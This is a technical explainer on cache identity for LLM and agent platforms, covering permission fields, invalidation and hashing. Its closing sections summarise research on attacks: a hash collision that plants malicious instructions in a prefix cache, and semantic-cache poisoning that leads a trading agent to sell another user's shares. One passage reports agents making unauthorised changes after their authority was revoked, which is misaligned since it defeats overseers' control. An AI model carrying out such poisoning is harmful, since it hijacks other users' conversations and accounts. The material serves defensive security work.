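| One per permission set | 3 × 20 = 60 | 1,140 (95%) |
| One for the whole company | 20 | 1,180 (98.3%) |

A permission-set key gets almost as many hits as a company-wide key, without giving clerks the managers' answers. The number of sets can stay small even with fairly detailed rules. For example, the medical dataset that Sun and colleagues used to test access control has four roles with four permission levels each, which makes 16 sets however many people hold each role.

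This depends on the list being complete. Suppose a separate system controls access to the fraud notes, and the platform leaves that permission out of its hash. If managers and clerks have otherwise identical permissions, the cache treats them as one group. It then holds 40 entries instead of 60, and the hit rate rises to 96.7%. But clerks can receive the fraud notes in an answer cached for a manager, and managers can receive an answer cached for a clerk, which omits the notes.

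Role names are a poor substitute for a list of permissions in a cache key. In a discussion about Drupal, a web publishing system, one developer pointed out that a cache keyed on roles would serve outdated pages after someone changed a role's permissions. If managers lost access to a page, for example, their key would still contain "manager" and match the old entry. Drupal instead computes a hash of the user's permissions when a request arrives and uses the hash to look up the cache entry.

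Two people can also have identical permissions but see different data, such as when clerks may read only the orders assigned to them. The key must then include the assigned orders or the clerk's identity. The key must also include the user's identity for questions containing "I" or "my", because Priya has the same permissions as Mara but didn't approve Mara's refund.

A cache key that contains the user field also needs the permissions field, unless a permission change invalidates the entry. Drupal's *Cache contexts* calls it pointless to vary an entry by both, since each user has one set of permissions. That set can change, but Drupal can still omit the permissions field because it keeps a separate marker on the entry that invalidates it when permissions change. Drupal's automated *CacheContextOptimizationTest* removes the permissions field from such a key, revokes a permission, and confirms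 that the page changes.

### What finer keys cost

Web browsers offer a measured precedent. Chrome used to cache each file under its address alone, so an image that one site had loaded was available to every other site. By timing how quickly a file loaded, a site could work out whether the user had visited another site. According to Chrome for Developers' *Gaining security and privacy by partitioning the cache*, version 86, released in 2020, began adding two fields to the key: the site the user is visiting and the site of the frame that requests the file. If sites A and B both show the same image, the keys change as follows:

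| Page | Old key | New key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site A | (image) | (A, A, image) |
| Site B | (image) | (B, B, image) |

The browser now downloads the image twice. Overall, cache misses rose by about 3.6% and data loaded from the network by about 4%. The time to first visible content changed by only about 0.3%.

The two new fields did not stop attacks that use cross-site navigation. When one site sends the user to a page on another, Chrome derives both fields from the destination address. An attacker who chose that address could therefore control both fields and test whether a file was in the victim site's part of the cache. *Intent to Ship* (Williams, 2025) announced another field that records whether the navigation came from a different site. An earlier trial at 1% scale found no significant effect on performance.

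Cache isolation can slow LLM platforms far more than browsers, because many LLM requests begin with the same long instructions. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that giving each user a separate prefix cache increased the wait for the first token by 50.41% on one large Qwen model and 118% on DeepSeek-R1. Isolating only the sensitive parts of prompts reduced these increases to 11.74% and 34.28%.

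The delay caused by giving each tenant a separate cache also depends on how busy the system is. *Mirage* (2026) tested 64 tenants whose prompts all began with the same sensitive text. At eight requests per second, separate caches produced the first token in 88 milliseconds. Near the system's capacity, they took 1,858 milliseconds, compared with 542 for an unprotected shared cache, because the processors repeated the same work for every tenant and requests queued up. Isolating only sensitive text still took 1,777 milliseconds, because the shared text was itself sensitive. *Mirage*'s own method, which shares the stored state but delays replies to hide which requests were cache hits, took 611 milliseconds.

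These drawbacks arise because the tenants could have reused the same state. But Acme and Birch can never correctly share an answer about order 1042, so including the tenant in that answer's cache identity prevents only wrong hits.

### A complete key for Mara's question

Mara asks "Can we refund order 1042?" on an internal screen, while version 12 of the refund policy is in force. The platform could build the cache identity like this:

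| Field | Place | Value for Mara's request | Request that misses because of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | Partition | `acme` | The Birch clerk's |
| Key-format version | Key | `3` | Any request, if the only match is an older-format entry |
| Principal | Key | `mara`, through `support-agent`, delegation `88` | Cole's |
| Effective permissions | Key | Hash of "propose refunds, read fraud notes, read orders" | Cole's |
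| Policy version | Key | `refunds-12` | Any made under version 13 |
| Model, system-prompt and tool versions | Key | `model-5`, `prompt-31`, `tools-9` | Any made after an upgrade |
| Normalised question | Key | `can we refund order 1042?` | One about another order |
| Task scope | Key | `new-conversation` | One that follows earlier messages |
| Version of the data read | Metadata | Order 1042, revision 7 | Any made after the order changes |
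| Data class | Metadata | Internal; readers are Acme's support staff | Mara's, in the customer chat |

The platform joins the seven key fields into one string, using an encoding that keeps their boundaries clear. It then hashes the string and looks up the hash in Acme's partition.

Cole's request misses because both the principal and the permissions differ. If Acme removed the principal from the key so that managers could share answers, Priya's request would hit but Cole's would still miss. The Birch clerk's request differs in several fields, but this doesn't matter because the platform searches only Birch's partition.

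The request under version 13 is easier to get wrong, because only the policy version changes if Mara repeats the question just after the switch. If an engineer leaves that field out of the identity, the cache can return the old answer.

Zeng and Jin also found that some fields overlap and others are irreplaceable when they removed checks from their system one at a time. Removing the company check let no wrong answers through, because other checks still caught the difference. Removing the check on the reporting period, question type, tool output, evidence, model or model settings let one wrong answer through each time.

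They then ran 2,376 requests that resembled stored ones. Some were harmless paraphrases, and the rest differed in ways that made reuse unsafe. A cache that checked only similarity and document versions accepted 87.18% of the unsafe requests, while the full system accepted none. The unsafe requests changed the fields that the full system checks, so its perfect score doesn't show that its list of fields is complete, and the list still doesn't include the user.

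### When a field can be left out

Too many fields can make a cache useless. If the key contains a session number that doesn't affect the answer, no two sessions can share a cached answer, and engineers will be tempted to remove fields until the hit rate recovers. They need a way to tell which fields are safe to remove.

A platform can leave a field out if three things hold for all the requests that would then share an entry:

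1. They have the same correct result.
2. Everyone who would see the result is allowed to see it.
3. A fast reply reveals nothing sensitive about earlier requests.

The first two apply the same-result and entitlement conditions to a single field. The third is easy to overlook, but prefix caches illustrate why it is needed. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the same opening tokens always produce the same stored state, whichever tenant sent them. The second tenant also gets no new text from a hit, because it supplied those tokens itself. But the faster reply reveals that somebody has already sent the same text, and that fact may be secret if the text is, for example, the opening of a confidential contract.

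The question "What does 'chargeback' mean?" passes all three parts if the agent answers from general knowledge and no company's instructions affect the wording. The platform can keep such answers in a partition that all tenants share. It should decide which answers qualify by checking the labels on everything that went into them, not by whether the question sounds harmless.

Chrome's developers have argued over a similar exception. In *Intent to ship*, Meenan (2025) proposed returning some very common files, such as analytics scripts and video players, to a cache keyed by address alone. The list would start with 100 to 200 entries and stay below 500. Each file must be the same for every site, its address can't contain query parameters, its response can't set cookies, and its owner has to agree. The exception would apply only when the browser allows third-party cookies, which already let companies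 track users between sites.

A file must be popular as well as public to get onto the list. Popularity matters for both privacy and savings. Meenan gave the example of an old version of jQuery, a widely used code library. Anyone may download it, but if only one site still uses that version, finding it in the cache reveals that the user has visited that site.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was strongly negative about the proposal. Critics in the discussion also objected that the list would favour large companies; about 30% of the candidate files came from Google. Reviewer Rick Byers found the initial performance gains a bit underwhelming but approved the proposal in December 2025, partly because small sites that use the same tools could share the benefit of one download.

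A developer can sometimes leave a field out of the cache identity by redesigning the stored result so that it no longer depends on that field. *ToolFence* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, reuses decisions between sessions in this way. For a bank transfer, its cache stores only the rule that the amount and recipient must come from the authenticated user's request. Each new session supplies its own values, and the system checks them against that session's policies. If the cache instead stored "allow a transfer of 100 to account A", its identity would have to include the session. Caching halved the number of calls to the model that evaluates such requests, while the success rate of attacks stayed near zero.

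## What happens to stored results when permissions, policies or data change?

Suppose Mara asks "Is there anything unusual about order 1042?" and the cache stores an answer that quotes the fraud notes. Every field in the cache identity is correct at that moment. Two minutes later, Acme moves Mara to another team and withdraws her access to the notes, but the stored answer still quotes them. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* points out that a cache keyed only on the input can't detect that an answer is out of date.

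A platform can stop serving outdated results in four ways. It can let each entry expire after its TTL, delete entries when something changes, or check on every hit that the entry is still valid (revalidation). It can also put a version or an epoch in the key. An epoch is a counter that advances when a resource or a grant of authority changes.

| Method | Longest a wrong result can survive | Cost | Typical failure |
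| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry by TTL | The whole TTL | Repeating work whose result was still right | The TTL is too long for the data |
| Version or epoch in the key | Until the new value reaches the software that builds the key | Reading the current value for every request | A change advances no epoch |
| Deletion on change | Until the deletion message arrives, or the TTL ends if it never does | Tracking which entries depend on what | A lost message, or a slow run that stores its result after the deletion |
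| Revalidation on each hit | The gap between check and reply, plus any lag in the data checked | An extra lookup on every hit | The check leaves out a condition |

### Mara loses access at minute 2

Suppose the cache stores Mara's answer at 0:00 with a 10-minute TTL, Acme revokes her access at 2:00, and the platform receives the revocation 5 seconds later.

| Method | Last moment Mara can get the notes | Time since revocation |
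| --- | --- | --- |
| TTL only | 10:00 | 8 minutes |
| Epoch in the key | 2:05 | 5 seconds |
| Deletion | 2:05 | 5 seconds |
| Deletion, message lost | 10:00 | 8 minutes |
| Deletion, slow run | 12:20 | 10 minutes 20 seconds |
| Revalidation against the live permission system | 2:00 | Almost none |

If a cache relies only on a TTL, it can keep serving an outdated result until the TTL expires. When a change happens 2 minutes after a result is stored, a 10-minute TTL leaves 8 minutes of exposure, while a 3-minute TTL leaves 1. With the shorter TTL, however, the platform would have to recompute a popular answer 20 times an hour instead of 6.

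If the key includes an epoch, the revocation advances Mara's counter from 4 to 5. From 2:05 the platform builds her keys with a 5, so the old entry no longer matches. A hash of her effective permissions has the same effect, as long as the platform reads those permissions each time it builds a key. If it caches them for 5 minutes and last fetched them at 1:00, her key stays the same until 6:00.

Deletion alone can't prevent the race in the table's slow run. At 1:50 Mara asks about the order in different words. The agent opens the notes at 1:55, while she still has access, and stores its answer at 2:20. The deletion ran 15 seconds before that, so the new entry stays in the cache for its full 10 minutes. An epoch prevents this if the platform builds the key from the epoch value it read when the run began. The late answer is then stored under epoch 4, which Mara's new requests don't use.

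Revalidation leaves only the risk that something changes between the check and the next step. Even a short gap matters when that step is an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports tests in which an agent's authority was revoked just before its first write. With four of the models tested, the agent still made unauthorised changes in all three unprotected runs.

### TTLs add up

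A TTL works without a signal from the source, so it is a good backstop for the other methods, but choosing its length is harder. Zhai and colleagues argue that using one TTL for every tool is either unsafe or wasteful, because an encyclopaedia entry may stay accurate for weeks and a share price for seconds. Their system uses a language model to sort calls into types with different TTLs, and it extracts such features with nearly 90% accuracy. If it mistook a share price for static knowledge, the price would stay in the cache for an hour instead of a minute.

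When one cache feeds another, stale data can also outlast the TTL of either cache. Suppose the tool-result cache and the answer cache both use a TTL of 10 minutes. The tool-result cache stores a fraud note at 0:00, and at 2:00 an analyst clears the order and removes the note. At 9:59 Priya asks about the order. The agent reads the old note from the tool-result cache and writes a new answer, which the answer cache keeps until 19:59, almost 18 minutes after the note was removed. To prevent this, the platform can make each answer expire no later than the first of the cached results it uses, which here would be one second after the answer was written.

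### Deleting the right entries

Deleting outdated entries requires knowing which ones a change affects. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu and Canedo, 2026) studies agents that remember how to fix rejected requests. For example, when a billing service rejects a discount code, it can reply with the correct code for the customer's plan, and the agent stores that fix. In the paper's design, servers label each fix with the tables it came from and their versions. Every later response lists the current versions, so the agent can delete fixes whose tables have changed.

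Some fixes depend on chains of records, so the server keeps a graph of the links between records and follows it when one changes. When a plan's code changes from SUMMERSALE25 to WINTERLAUNCH26, the server has to follow the graph as it was before the update, because the new data contains no link to SUMMERSALE25 but agents may still hold fixes that mention it.

In about 9,400 test runs with seven models, when one row changed and the agent deleted every fix from that table, it also lost correct fixes. For five of the models, the share of affected requests that succeeded at the first attempt fell to zero. Deleting by row removed only the wrong fixes and, for four models, cut token cost by 29 to 33% from the baseline. The labels made responses 15% larger.

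An entry can be marked as revoked without being deleted. Many agent-memory systems, which store facts between conversations, keep superseded facts for audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five of these systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

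None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Depending on the system and how the policies were entered, it never recorded the revocation, recorded it where the application couldn't see it, or exposed it but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both the old and new policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues propose revalidation, which means checking whether a record is still valid each time an agent reads it.

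### When the dependencies are known only afterwards

Wu and Canedo's server can label a fix because programmers listed the tables each rule uses. An agent's run has no such list, so the platform can't determine in advance whether the answer will depend on the fraud notes.

Tools that compile software have the same problem. Heydon, Levin and Yu, in *Caching Function Calls Using Precise Dependencies* (2000), illustrate it with a small function:

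$$f(x, y, z) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x > 0 \\ z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The call $f(1, 2, 3)$ returns 2 without using $z$, so a cache could safely reuse that result for $f(1, 2, 7)$. A key made from all three arguments would miss this reuse, but a key that leaves out $z$ would give wrong results whenever $x$ is zero or negative. Which arguments matter depends on the value of $x$, which the function reads as it runs.

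Their build system, Vesta, uses a two-stage lookup. The primary key contains what Vesta knows before the call, normally the function's code and its simple arguments. While the function runs, Vesta records everything else it reads, with a hash of each value. A later lookup takes four steps:

1. Vesta computes the primary key and sends it to the cache.
2. The cache finds all entries with that key and returns the names of everything they depended on.
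3. Vesta looks up the current values of those names and sends back their hashes.
4. The cache looks for an entry whose recorded values all match, and returns its result if there is one.

Acme's platform could do the same for "Is there anything unusual about order 1042?" Its primary key would hold the fields it knows in advance, such as the principal and the question. Suppose two stored answers share that key:

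| Recorded dependency | Answer A | Answer B | Current value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1042 | Revision 7 | Revision 7 | Revision 7 |
| Fraud notes on the order | None exist | Revision 1 | Revision 1 |
| May this user read the notes? | Not checked | Yes | Yes |

The platform returns answer B. Answer A no longer matches because it depended on there being no notes, and somebody has since added one. This kind of dependency is easy to miss because the agent read nothing. Vesta covers it by recording failed lookups, so a file that appears later counts as a change. Mara's revocation changes the current value in the last row to "No" at 2:00, so answer B stops matching too.

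Heydon and colleagues state the condition for a correct hit as

$$\big(\forall p \in d:\; \text{Value}(p, c_1) = \text{Value}(p, c_2)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Eval}(e, c_1) = \text{Eval}(e, c_2)$$

Here $e$ is the expression to evaluate, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the old and new contexts, and $d$ is the set of dependencies Vesta recorded in $c_1$. If every dependency in $d$ has the same value in $c_2$, the result must be the same. Heydon and colleagues proved this for the core of Vesta's language with a mechanical theorem prover. The proof exposed a couple of subtle errors in their earlier rules. On the workstations they used, a lookup took about 70 milliseconds and storing an entry took 22.

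The guarantee depends on a complete record of what each run read. Vesta gets one by running each tool in a file system that reports every access. An agent with a web browser or an unrestricted command line can read things that the platform never records. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which describes a database for logs of agent runs, proposes storing a similar record with every cached judgement, covering the log's state, the query and the model configuration.

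### Using the history of tool calls as a version

A platform does not need version numbers if it tracks every change itself. Kumar and colleagues built TVCACHE for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task many times and receives rewards for success. Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that only that attempt's tool calls can change. Two attempts that start in the same state and make the same calls in the same order should therefore reach the same state.

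TVCACHE stores past calls as a tree and reports a hit only if the attempt's whole sequence of calls matches a path from the root. In the earlier example of `foo.py`, "print" and "print, patch, print" are different paths, so the last print can't return the text from before the patch. If only the beginning of the sequence matches, TVCACHE copies the sandbox saved where the match ends, if there is one, and runs only the remaining calls. It saves a sandbox only if repeating the call would take longer than saving and restoring the copy. Developers can mark tools that change nothing, and TVCACHE ignores calls to those tools when it compares sequences.

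Average hit rates were 14 to 25% for command-line tasks, 33% for database queries and 64% for questions about videos. In the best case, the cache cut the median tool call time from 18.68 seconds to 2.70. Rewards during training were about the same with and without the cache, as they should be if its results are correct.

One of the reported speedups looks too high. A database query took 6.5 milliseconds on a cache hit and 56.6 otherwise, and Kumar and colleagues multiply the ratio of these times by the hit rate to get an expected speedup of 2.9 times. But only a third of queries hit the cache, so the average query takes about 40 milliseconds and the speedup is roughly 1.4 times.

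TVCACHE assumes that a tool's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox. Acme's order database breaks this assumption, because Cole can edit order 1042 while Mara's agent is working. Two runs with identical histories could then get different versions of the order.

### Checking an old answer against new evidence

Shah's system, mentioned earlier for its measure of wrong cached answers, revalidates the answer itself. When a question arrives, the system first gets the relevant documents, from a new search or from stored search results. It then reuses an old answer only if four things hold:

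- The new question is close in meaning to the old one.
- The documents largely overlap with those behind the old answer.
- The passages they share have the same versions.
- At least 60% of the answer's content words appear in the documents.

If any check fails, the model writes a new answer. Shah tested this with one 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote 12,000 answers across two datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, Shah also ran the changed-number test described earlier. An ordinary semantic cache gave a wrong cached answer to 35% of queries. The four checks cut this to zero, but the share of queries answered from the cache also fell, from 62% to 0.5%.

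With the version check, the cache also lost most of its speed advantage. The typical response, averaged over all the HotpotQA tests, took 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.09 without an answer cache and 0.56 with the ordinary one. Shah attributes part of this to a calibration fault. The version check reacted to small differences in the model's wording even when the documents were identical, which reduced hits on exact repeats from 41% to under 5%.

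Removing the word-overlap check raised the share of queries that received a wrong cached answer by about 12 percentage points on both datasets, while removing the document-overlap or version check made almost no difference. Shah keeps those two as low-overhead extra protection, and Acme would need them. The word-overlap check also blocked wrong answers in tests where no document had changed, so part of its benefit must come from rejecting answers that were bad from the start. It is a weak test for a changed number. If a stored answer has ten content words and one is the old $80 limit, the other nine may all appear in the new policy, giving an overlap of 90%, well above the threshold.

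None of the four checks identifies the user, so they would detect an edited order but not the revocation of Mara's access, unless the document search itself applied her current permissions.

### When permissions and content both change

Revalidation is only as accurate as the permission data it reads, and large systems keep many copies of that data. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes the permission system behind Google services such as Drive and Photos, which keeps copies in more than 30 locations. If a copy lags slightly behind the latest permission change, someone who has already lost access can see new content.

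Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something to it. Suppose Alice removes Bob at second 100, Charlie writes at second 105, and Bob opens the document at second 106. If the nearest copy of the permissions dates from second 98, it still lists Bob, so he sees text that Charlie added after Bob lost access.

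The same thing can happen between two permission changes. Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it, which inherit the folder's permissions. If the system applies the second change without the first, Bob can read the documents.

Always checking the latest permissions would prevent both errors, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres on every check. Zanzibar instead gives every change a timestamp that respects cause and effect, and uses a consistency token that Google calls a zookie:

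1. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token containing the current time, here 105.
2. The application stores the token with the new text.
3. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the token with its permission check.
4. Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as second 105. These include Bob's removal at second 100, so it refuses.

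Most checks remain fast because most content isn't new. Checks with tokens more than 10 seconds old can usually be answered from a nearby copy, and they are about 100 times as common as checks with newer tokens.

Zanzibar also caches its decisions, with the time of the permission data in the cache key. Exact timestamps would almost never match, so it rounds them up to the next second or ten seconds, which lets many checks share an entry. Rounding up is safe because a check for a time slightly in the future waits until that time has passed.

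A content token guarantees only that the permission data is at least as new as the content. If the fraud notes date from last week, a check with their token can use any permission data from last week onwards, which could predate Mara's revocation. To enforce the revocation immediately, Acme's platform needs a token from the revocation. For a cached answer, the platform could store the newest token among the documents the agent read, and replace it with the revocation's token if that is newer. It would then send the stored token with the permission check on each cache hit.

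### What an epoch cannot do

An epoch works only if it advances before the next read that depends on the change. Yun and colleagues state the same condition for their per-resource epochs. Suppose order 1042 changes at 2:00, Cole asks about it at 2:03, and the notification arrives at 2:05. The platform builds Cole's key with the old epoch and returns the old answer. The notification prevents only later hits. Acme can prevent this by advancing the epoch in the same database transaction as the change and reading the epoch from that database on each lookup, which adds a database read to every request.

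If a source sends no signal when its data changes, its epoch never moves. Suppose the agent gets delivery updates from a courier's public website. The parcel leaves the depot, but Acme's platform receives no notice, so the stored result "waiting at depot" keeps matching. The platform has to use a short TTL or check the website again. Some sites provide HTTP validators, version tags that a client can send back to learn whether a page has changed without downloading it again. For web searches, Yun and colleagues allow reuse only within a single task.

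The system also checks for tools that developers have wrongly declared safe to cache. For tools declared safe, it reruns 5% of cache hits in the background and stops caching a tool the first time a new result differs from the cached one. At that rate, it catches a wrongly declared tool after an average of 20 wrong hits.

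## How can a key hold the right fields and still match the wrong request?

Suppose Acme's platform has collected every field it needs, and every value is current. It still has to turn those fields into a key and compare that key with the stored keys. Either step can make two different requests look the same.

Wu and colleagues describe the whole process with two formulas, the first of which appeared earlier:

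$$k = H(S(d, m), id) \qquad\qquad v = F(R(k, K), V)$$

As before, $S$ turns the input $d$ and metadata $m$ into bytes, and $H$ makes the key $k$ from these and the tenant or user label $id$. $R$ then searches the set of stored keys, $K$, for one that matches $k$. $F$ fetches the result $v$ that belongs to that key from the stored values, $V$. Wu and colleagues give four rules for doing this safely:

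| Rule | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound serialisation | $S(d_1, m_1) = S(d_2, m_2) \Rightarrow d_1 \simeq d_2$ | Two inputs become the same bytes only if they are equivalent |
| Separate namespaces | $id_1 \neq id_2 \Rightarrow k_1 \neq k_2$ | Different tenants or users never get the same key |
| Collision-resistant hashing | $x_1 \neq x_2:\ \Pr[H(x_1) = H(x_2)] \leq \text{negl}$ | The chance that different bytes get the same key is negligible |
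| Safe retrieval | $k' \in K,\ k \simeq k'$ | The cache returns a value only for an exact or near match that also obeys the other rules |

The four rules cover what happens to the fields after they are chosen. They don't replace the list of fields, because a key made only from the prompt can satisfy all four within one tenant.

### Joining the fields

The simplest way to combine fields is to write them one after another. Suppose a key contains the principal, the delegation number and the order number:

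- `mara` + `88` + `1042` = `mara881042`
- `mara` + `8` + `81042` = `mara881042`

These requests concern different orders under different delegations, but $S$ gives them the same bytes. No hash function can separate them after that.

Wu and colleagues give `hash(tenant_id + data)` as an example of tenant isolation. It has the same fault if the plus sign joins text and tenant names vary in length. A tenant called `acme` that asks about `24 orders` gets the same key as a tenant called `acme2` that asks about `4 orders`. If customers choose their own tenant names when they sign up, an attacker could pick one that produces a matching key.

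A separator between the fields helps only if it can't occur inside a field. If the platform uses `|`, a user who types `|` in a question may be able to make part of the question look like the next field. It is safer to put each field's length before the field. The two requests above then become `4:mara2:884:1042` and `4:mara1:85:81042`, and a program can split each string in only one way.

Missing values can accidentally recreate the shared default identity described earlier. Many programming languages convert an absent value to text such as `None`, so every request without a principal gets the same principal value in its key.

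### Information lost before hashing

vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models on their own hardware, used to identify an image by its pixel bytes alone. Those bytes don't record where each row ends. The same twelve pixels can make an image six wide and two high or one four wide and three high, and both would get the same key. Some images also store each pixel as a number that refers to a palette, a separate table of colours. Two of these can have identical pixel numbers but show different colours.

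Wu and colleagues tested this with a model that was supposed to keep dog photos out of a cat lovers' club. They changed only the recorded dimensions of a dog photo, which scrambled the picture, and the model found no dog in it. They then sent the original photo, which matched the scrambled one's cache entry and passed the review. vLLM now converts every image to one standard colour format and includes its dimensions in the hash.

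Splitting text into tokens can also lose information. A tokenizer may replace every character it doesn't recognise with the same "unknown" token, so two names that differ only in such a character become identical. This does little harm in a prefix cache, because the model receives only the tokens. It would matter more if the platform used the tokens to look up a tool result, because the tool receives the original name.

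$S$ does much less harm when it keeps too much. If the platform lists the same permissions in a different order each time, the keys differ, the cache misses and the platform repeats some work. So when engineers don't know whether a detail affects the result, leaving it in is safer.

### Weak and shortened hashes

A hash function has a limited number of possible outputs, so some inputs must share one. If a good hash function produces $b$ bits and the cache holds $N$ entries, the chance that any two of them collide by accident is roughly

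$$\frac{N^2}{2^{b+1}}$$

as long as the result is small. With 10,000 entries and 32-bit keys, it is about 1.2%. With a million entries and 64-bit keys, it is about 1 in 37 million.

An attacker can cause a key collision deliberately. vLLM made its prefix-cache keys with Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but not designed to resist attack. Wu and colleagues found a collision in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for about $0.05. They used it to store the model's state for malicious instructions under the key of an application's real opening instructions. Later requests that began with the real instructions matched that key, and the model continued as if it had read the malicious ones. The collision let someone else's text affect the conversation, which normally can't happen with a prefix cache.

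Wu and colleagues proposed two remedies, and vLLM now offers both as options. One is to use SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. Finding a collision in it takes about $2^{128}$ computations. The other is to mix a secret random number into the hash, so that attackers have to search for collisions by sending requests to the service instead of using their own computers. For a cache with 50,000 entries, they estimate that this search would take about $2^{40}$ requests and cost $88 million.

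Shortening a strong hash makes collisions much easier to find. Finding any two inputs that share a $b$-bit hash takes about $2^{b/2}$ attempts, so cutting SHA-256 from 256 bits to 64 reduces the work from $2^{128}$ attempts to $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion. An ordinary computer can make that many in under an hour. SGLang, another program for running models, used a shortened SHA-256 for some of its image keys.

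### LiteLLM and the first 20 characters

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives a company access to many model providers through one interface. Versions before 1.83.0 had a flaw because they used only part of a login token as the cache key.

A company can set LiteLLM to accept JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed tokens that users get when they log in. LiteLLM cached the identity record for each token so that it didn't have to look it up for every request. It used the first 20 characters of the token as the cache key.

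A JWT begins with a header that names the signing algorithm, followed by the user's details and the signature. Its encoding uses four characters for every three bytes, so the first 20 characters hold 15 bytes. For the common algorithm RS256, those bytes are typically `{"alg":"RS256",`. Everyone whose token used the same algorithm therefore had the same cache key.

An attacker with no account could forge a token that began the same way as a real user's token. If that user's record was in the cache, LiteLLM returned it, giving the attacker the user's identity and permissions. Because of the cache hit, LiteLLM skipped the check that should have exposed the forgery. By the same logic, it could have treated one honest employee as another.

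OSV's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. According to Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update*, the option was off by default and none of LiteLLM's cloud customers had turned it on. This limited the number of systems at risk. Veria Labs, which LiteLLM had hired to audit the gateway, found the flaw. The gateway now uses a SHA-256 hash of the whole token as the cache key.

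A reviewer with a list of required fields could easily have missed this fault, because the key came from the user's token. It was in $S$, which discarded everything in the token that identified the user.

A cache can return the wrong data even when the key is correct. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. The same bug may have exposed payment-related information, such as names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the bug to the software that connected its servers to a cache of user data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it, even though both requests had the right keys.

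OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check requires the platform to store the owner's identity with each value. It would also have worked for LiteLLM. If each entry had included a hash of the whole token, the gateway could have detected that the forged token was different.

### Matching by meaning

In an exact-match cache, two different requests share a key only when something has gone wrong. A semantic cache lets them match on purpose, by comparing the embedding $E(q)$ of the new question with the embedding $E(q_i)$ of each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The cache reports a hit if

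$$\cos(E(q), E(q_i)) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The popular package GPTCache sets it to 0.8 by default.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, call an embedding used as a cache key a "fuzzy hash". Similar texts must have similar embeddings, or paraphrases wouldn't match. This also helps an attacker, who can change a text a little at a time and keep the changes that bring its embedding closer to that of a chosen question. The same method doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, because changing one bit of the input should change about half the bits of the output, so even almost identical inputs get very different keys.

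They also give a lower bound on wrong hits. If a stored answer is right for a share $r$ of requests, and the cache returns it for a share $h$, then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{hit}] \geq 1 - \frac{r}{h}$$

If the answer is right for 30% of requests but the cache returns it for 40%, at least a quarter of the hits are wrong. If a stricter cache returns it for only 20%, the bound is negative, so it sets no minimum error rate. The formula therefore shows how many errors a loose threshold must cause, but it doesn't prove that every semantic cache must give wrong answers.

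Strict thresholds also let through many errors. *Similarity Is Not Validity* replayed public collections of prompts with a threshold of 0.90 and no attacker. A hit counted as valid only if the collection's labels put both prompts in the same group. By that measure, 84% of hits were invalid for 63,796 prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and 86% were invalid for 60,000 search queries.

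Raising the threshold further doesn't solve this, because some wrong pairs are more similar than some right ones. *SemanticALLI* gives the example of "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel". The two abbreviations refer to incompatible ways of crediting revenue to marketing channels, but the two requests have a similarity of about 0.96. Any threshold that accepts a paraphrase scoring 0.95 also accepts this pair. *SemanticALLI* therefore also checks that important terms match word for word. Acme's platform would need to do the same with order numbers, since questions about orders 1042 and 1043 differ by one digit.

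### Planting an answer

An attacker can deliberately cause a wrong hit by sending a request that the embedding model places close to a common question, but that leads the language model to write an answer of the attacker's choosing. The cache stores this answer and returns it to the next person who asks the common question. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, not direct access to the cache's storage.

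Zhang and colleagues automated this with a system called CacheAttack. They took 50 ordinary questions and 4,185 malicious instructions, and used a search program to add text to an instruction until the instruction's embedding came close to that of a question. When they then sent the questions, about 86% hit the planted entries, averaged over two cache designs. On caches built with commercial services, the hit rates were 80.6% for AWS and 88.3% for Microsoft Azure. The attacker didn't need the service's own embedding model. Text prepared with one of four public models still worked on the other three in 50 to 87% of cases.

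Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that cached tool calls together with their results. The hit rate was 90.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 87% to about 3%. In their case study, a financial agent could place stock orders. The attacker's request led the agent to write an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, and the cache stored that answer. Another user's harmless question about market news then matched the planted entry, and the agent sold shares from that user's account. Zhai and colleagues' rule against caching calls that change things would have prevented this.

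Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that the attack works without a search program. Their requests included the target question alongside text that steered the answer. They made 500 attempts per case, each with 1,000 other questions already in the cache, and counted an attempt as successful if the target question then returned the attacker's message. The success rates were 82% on AWS, 87% on Alibaba and 89% on Azure. In a test on GPTCache with 20 target questions and 20 paraphrases of each, 95.7% of the paraphrases also returned the planted answer.

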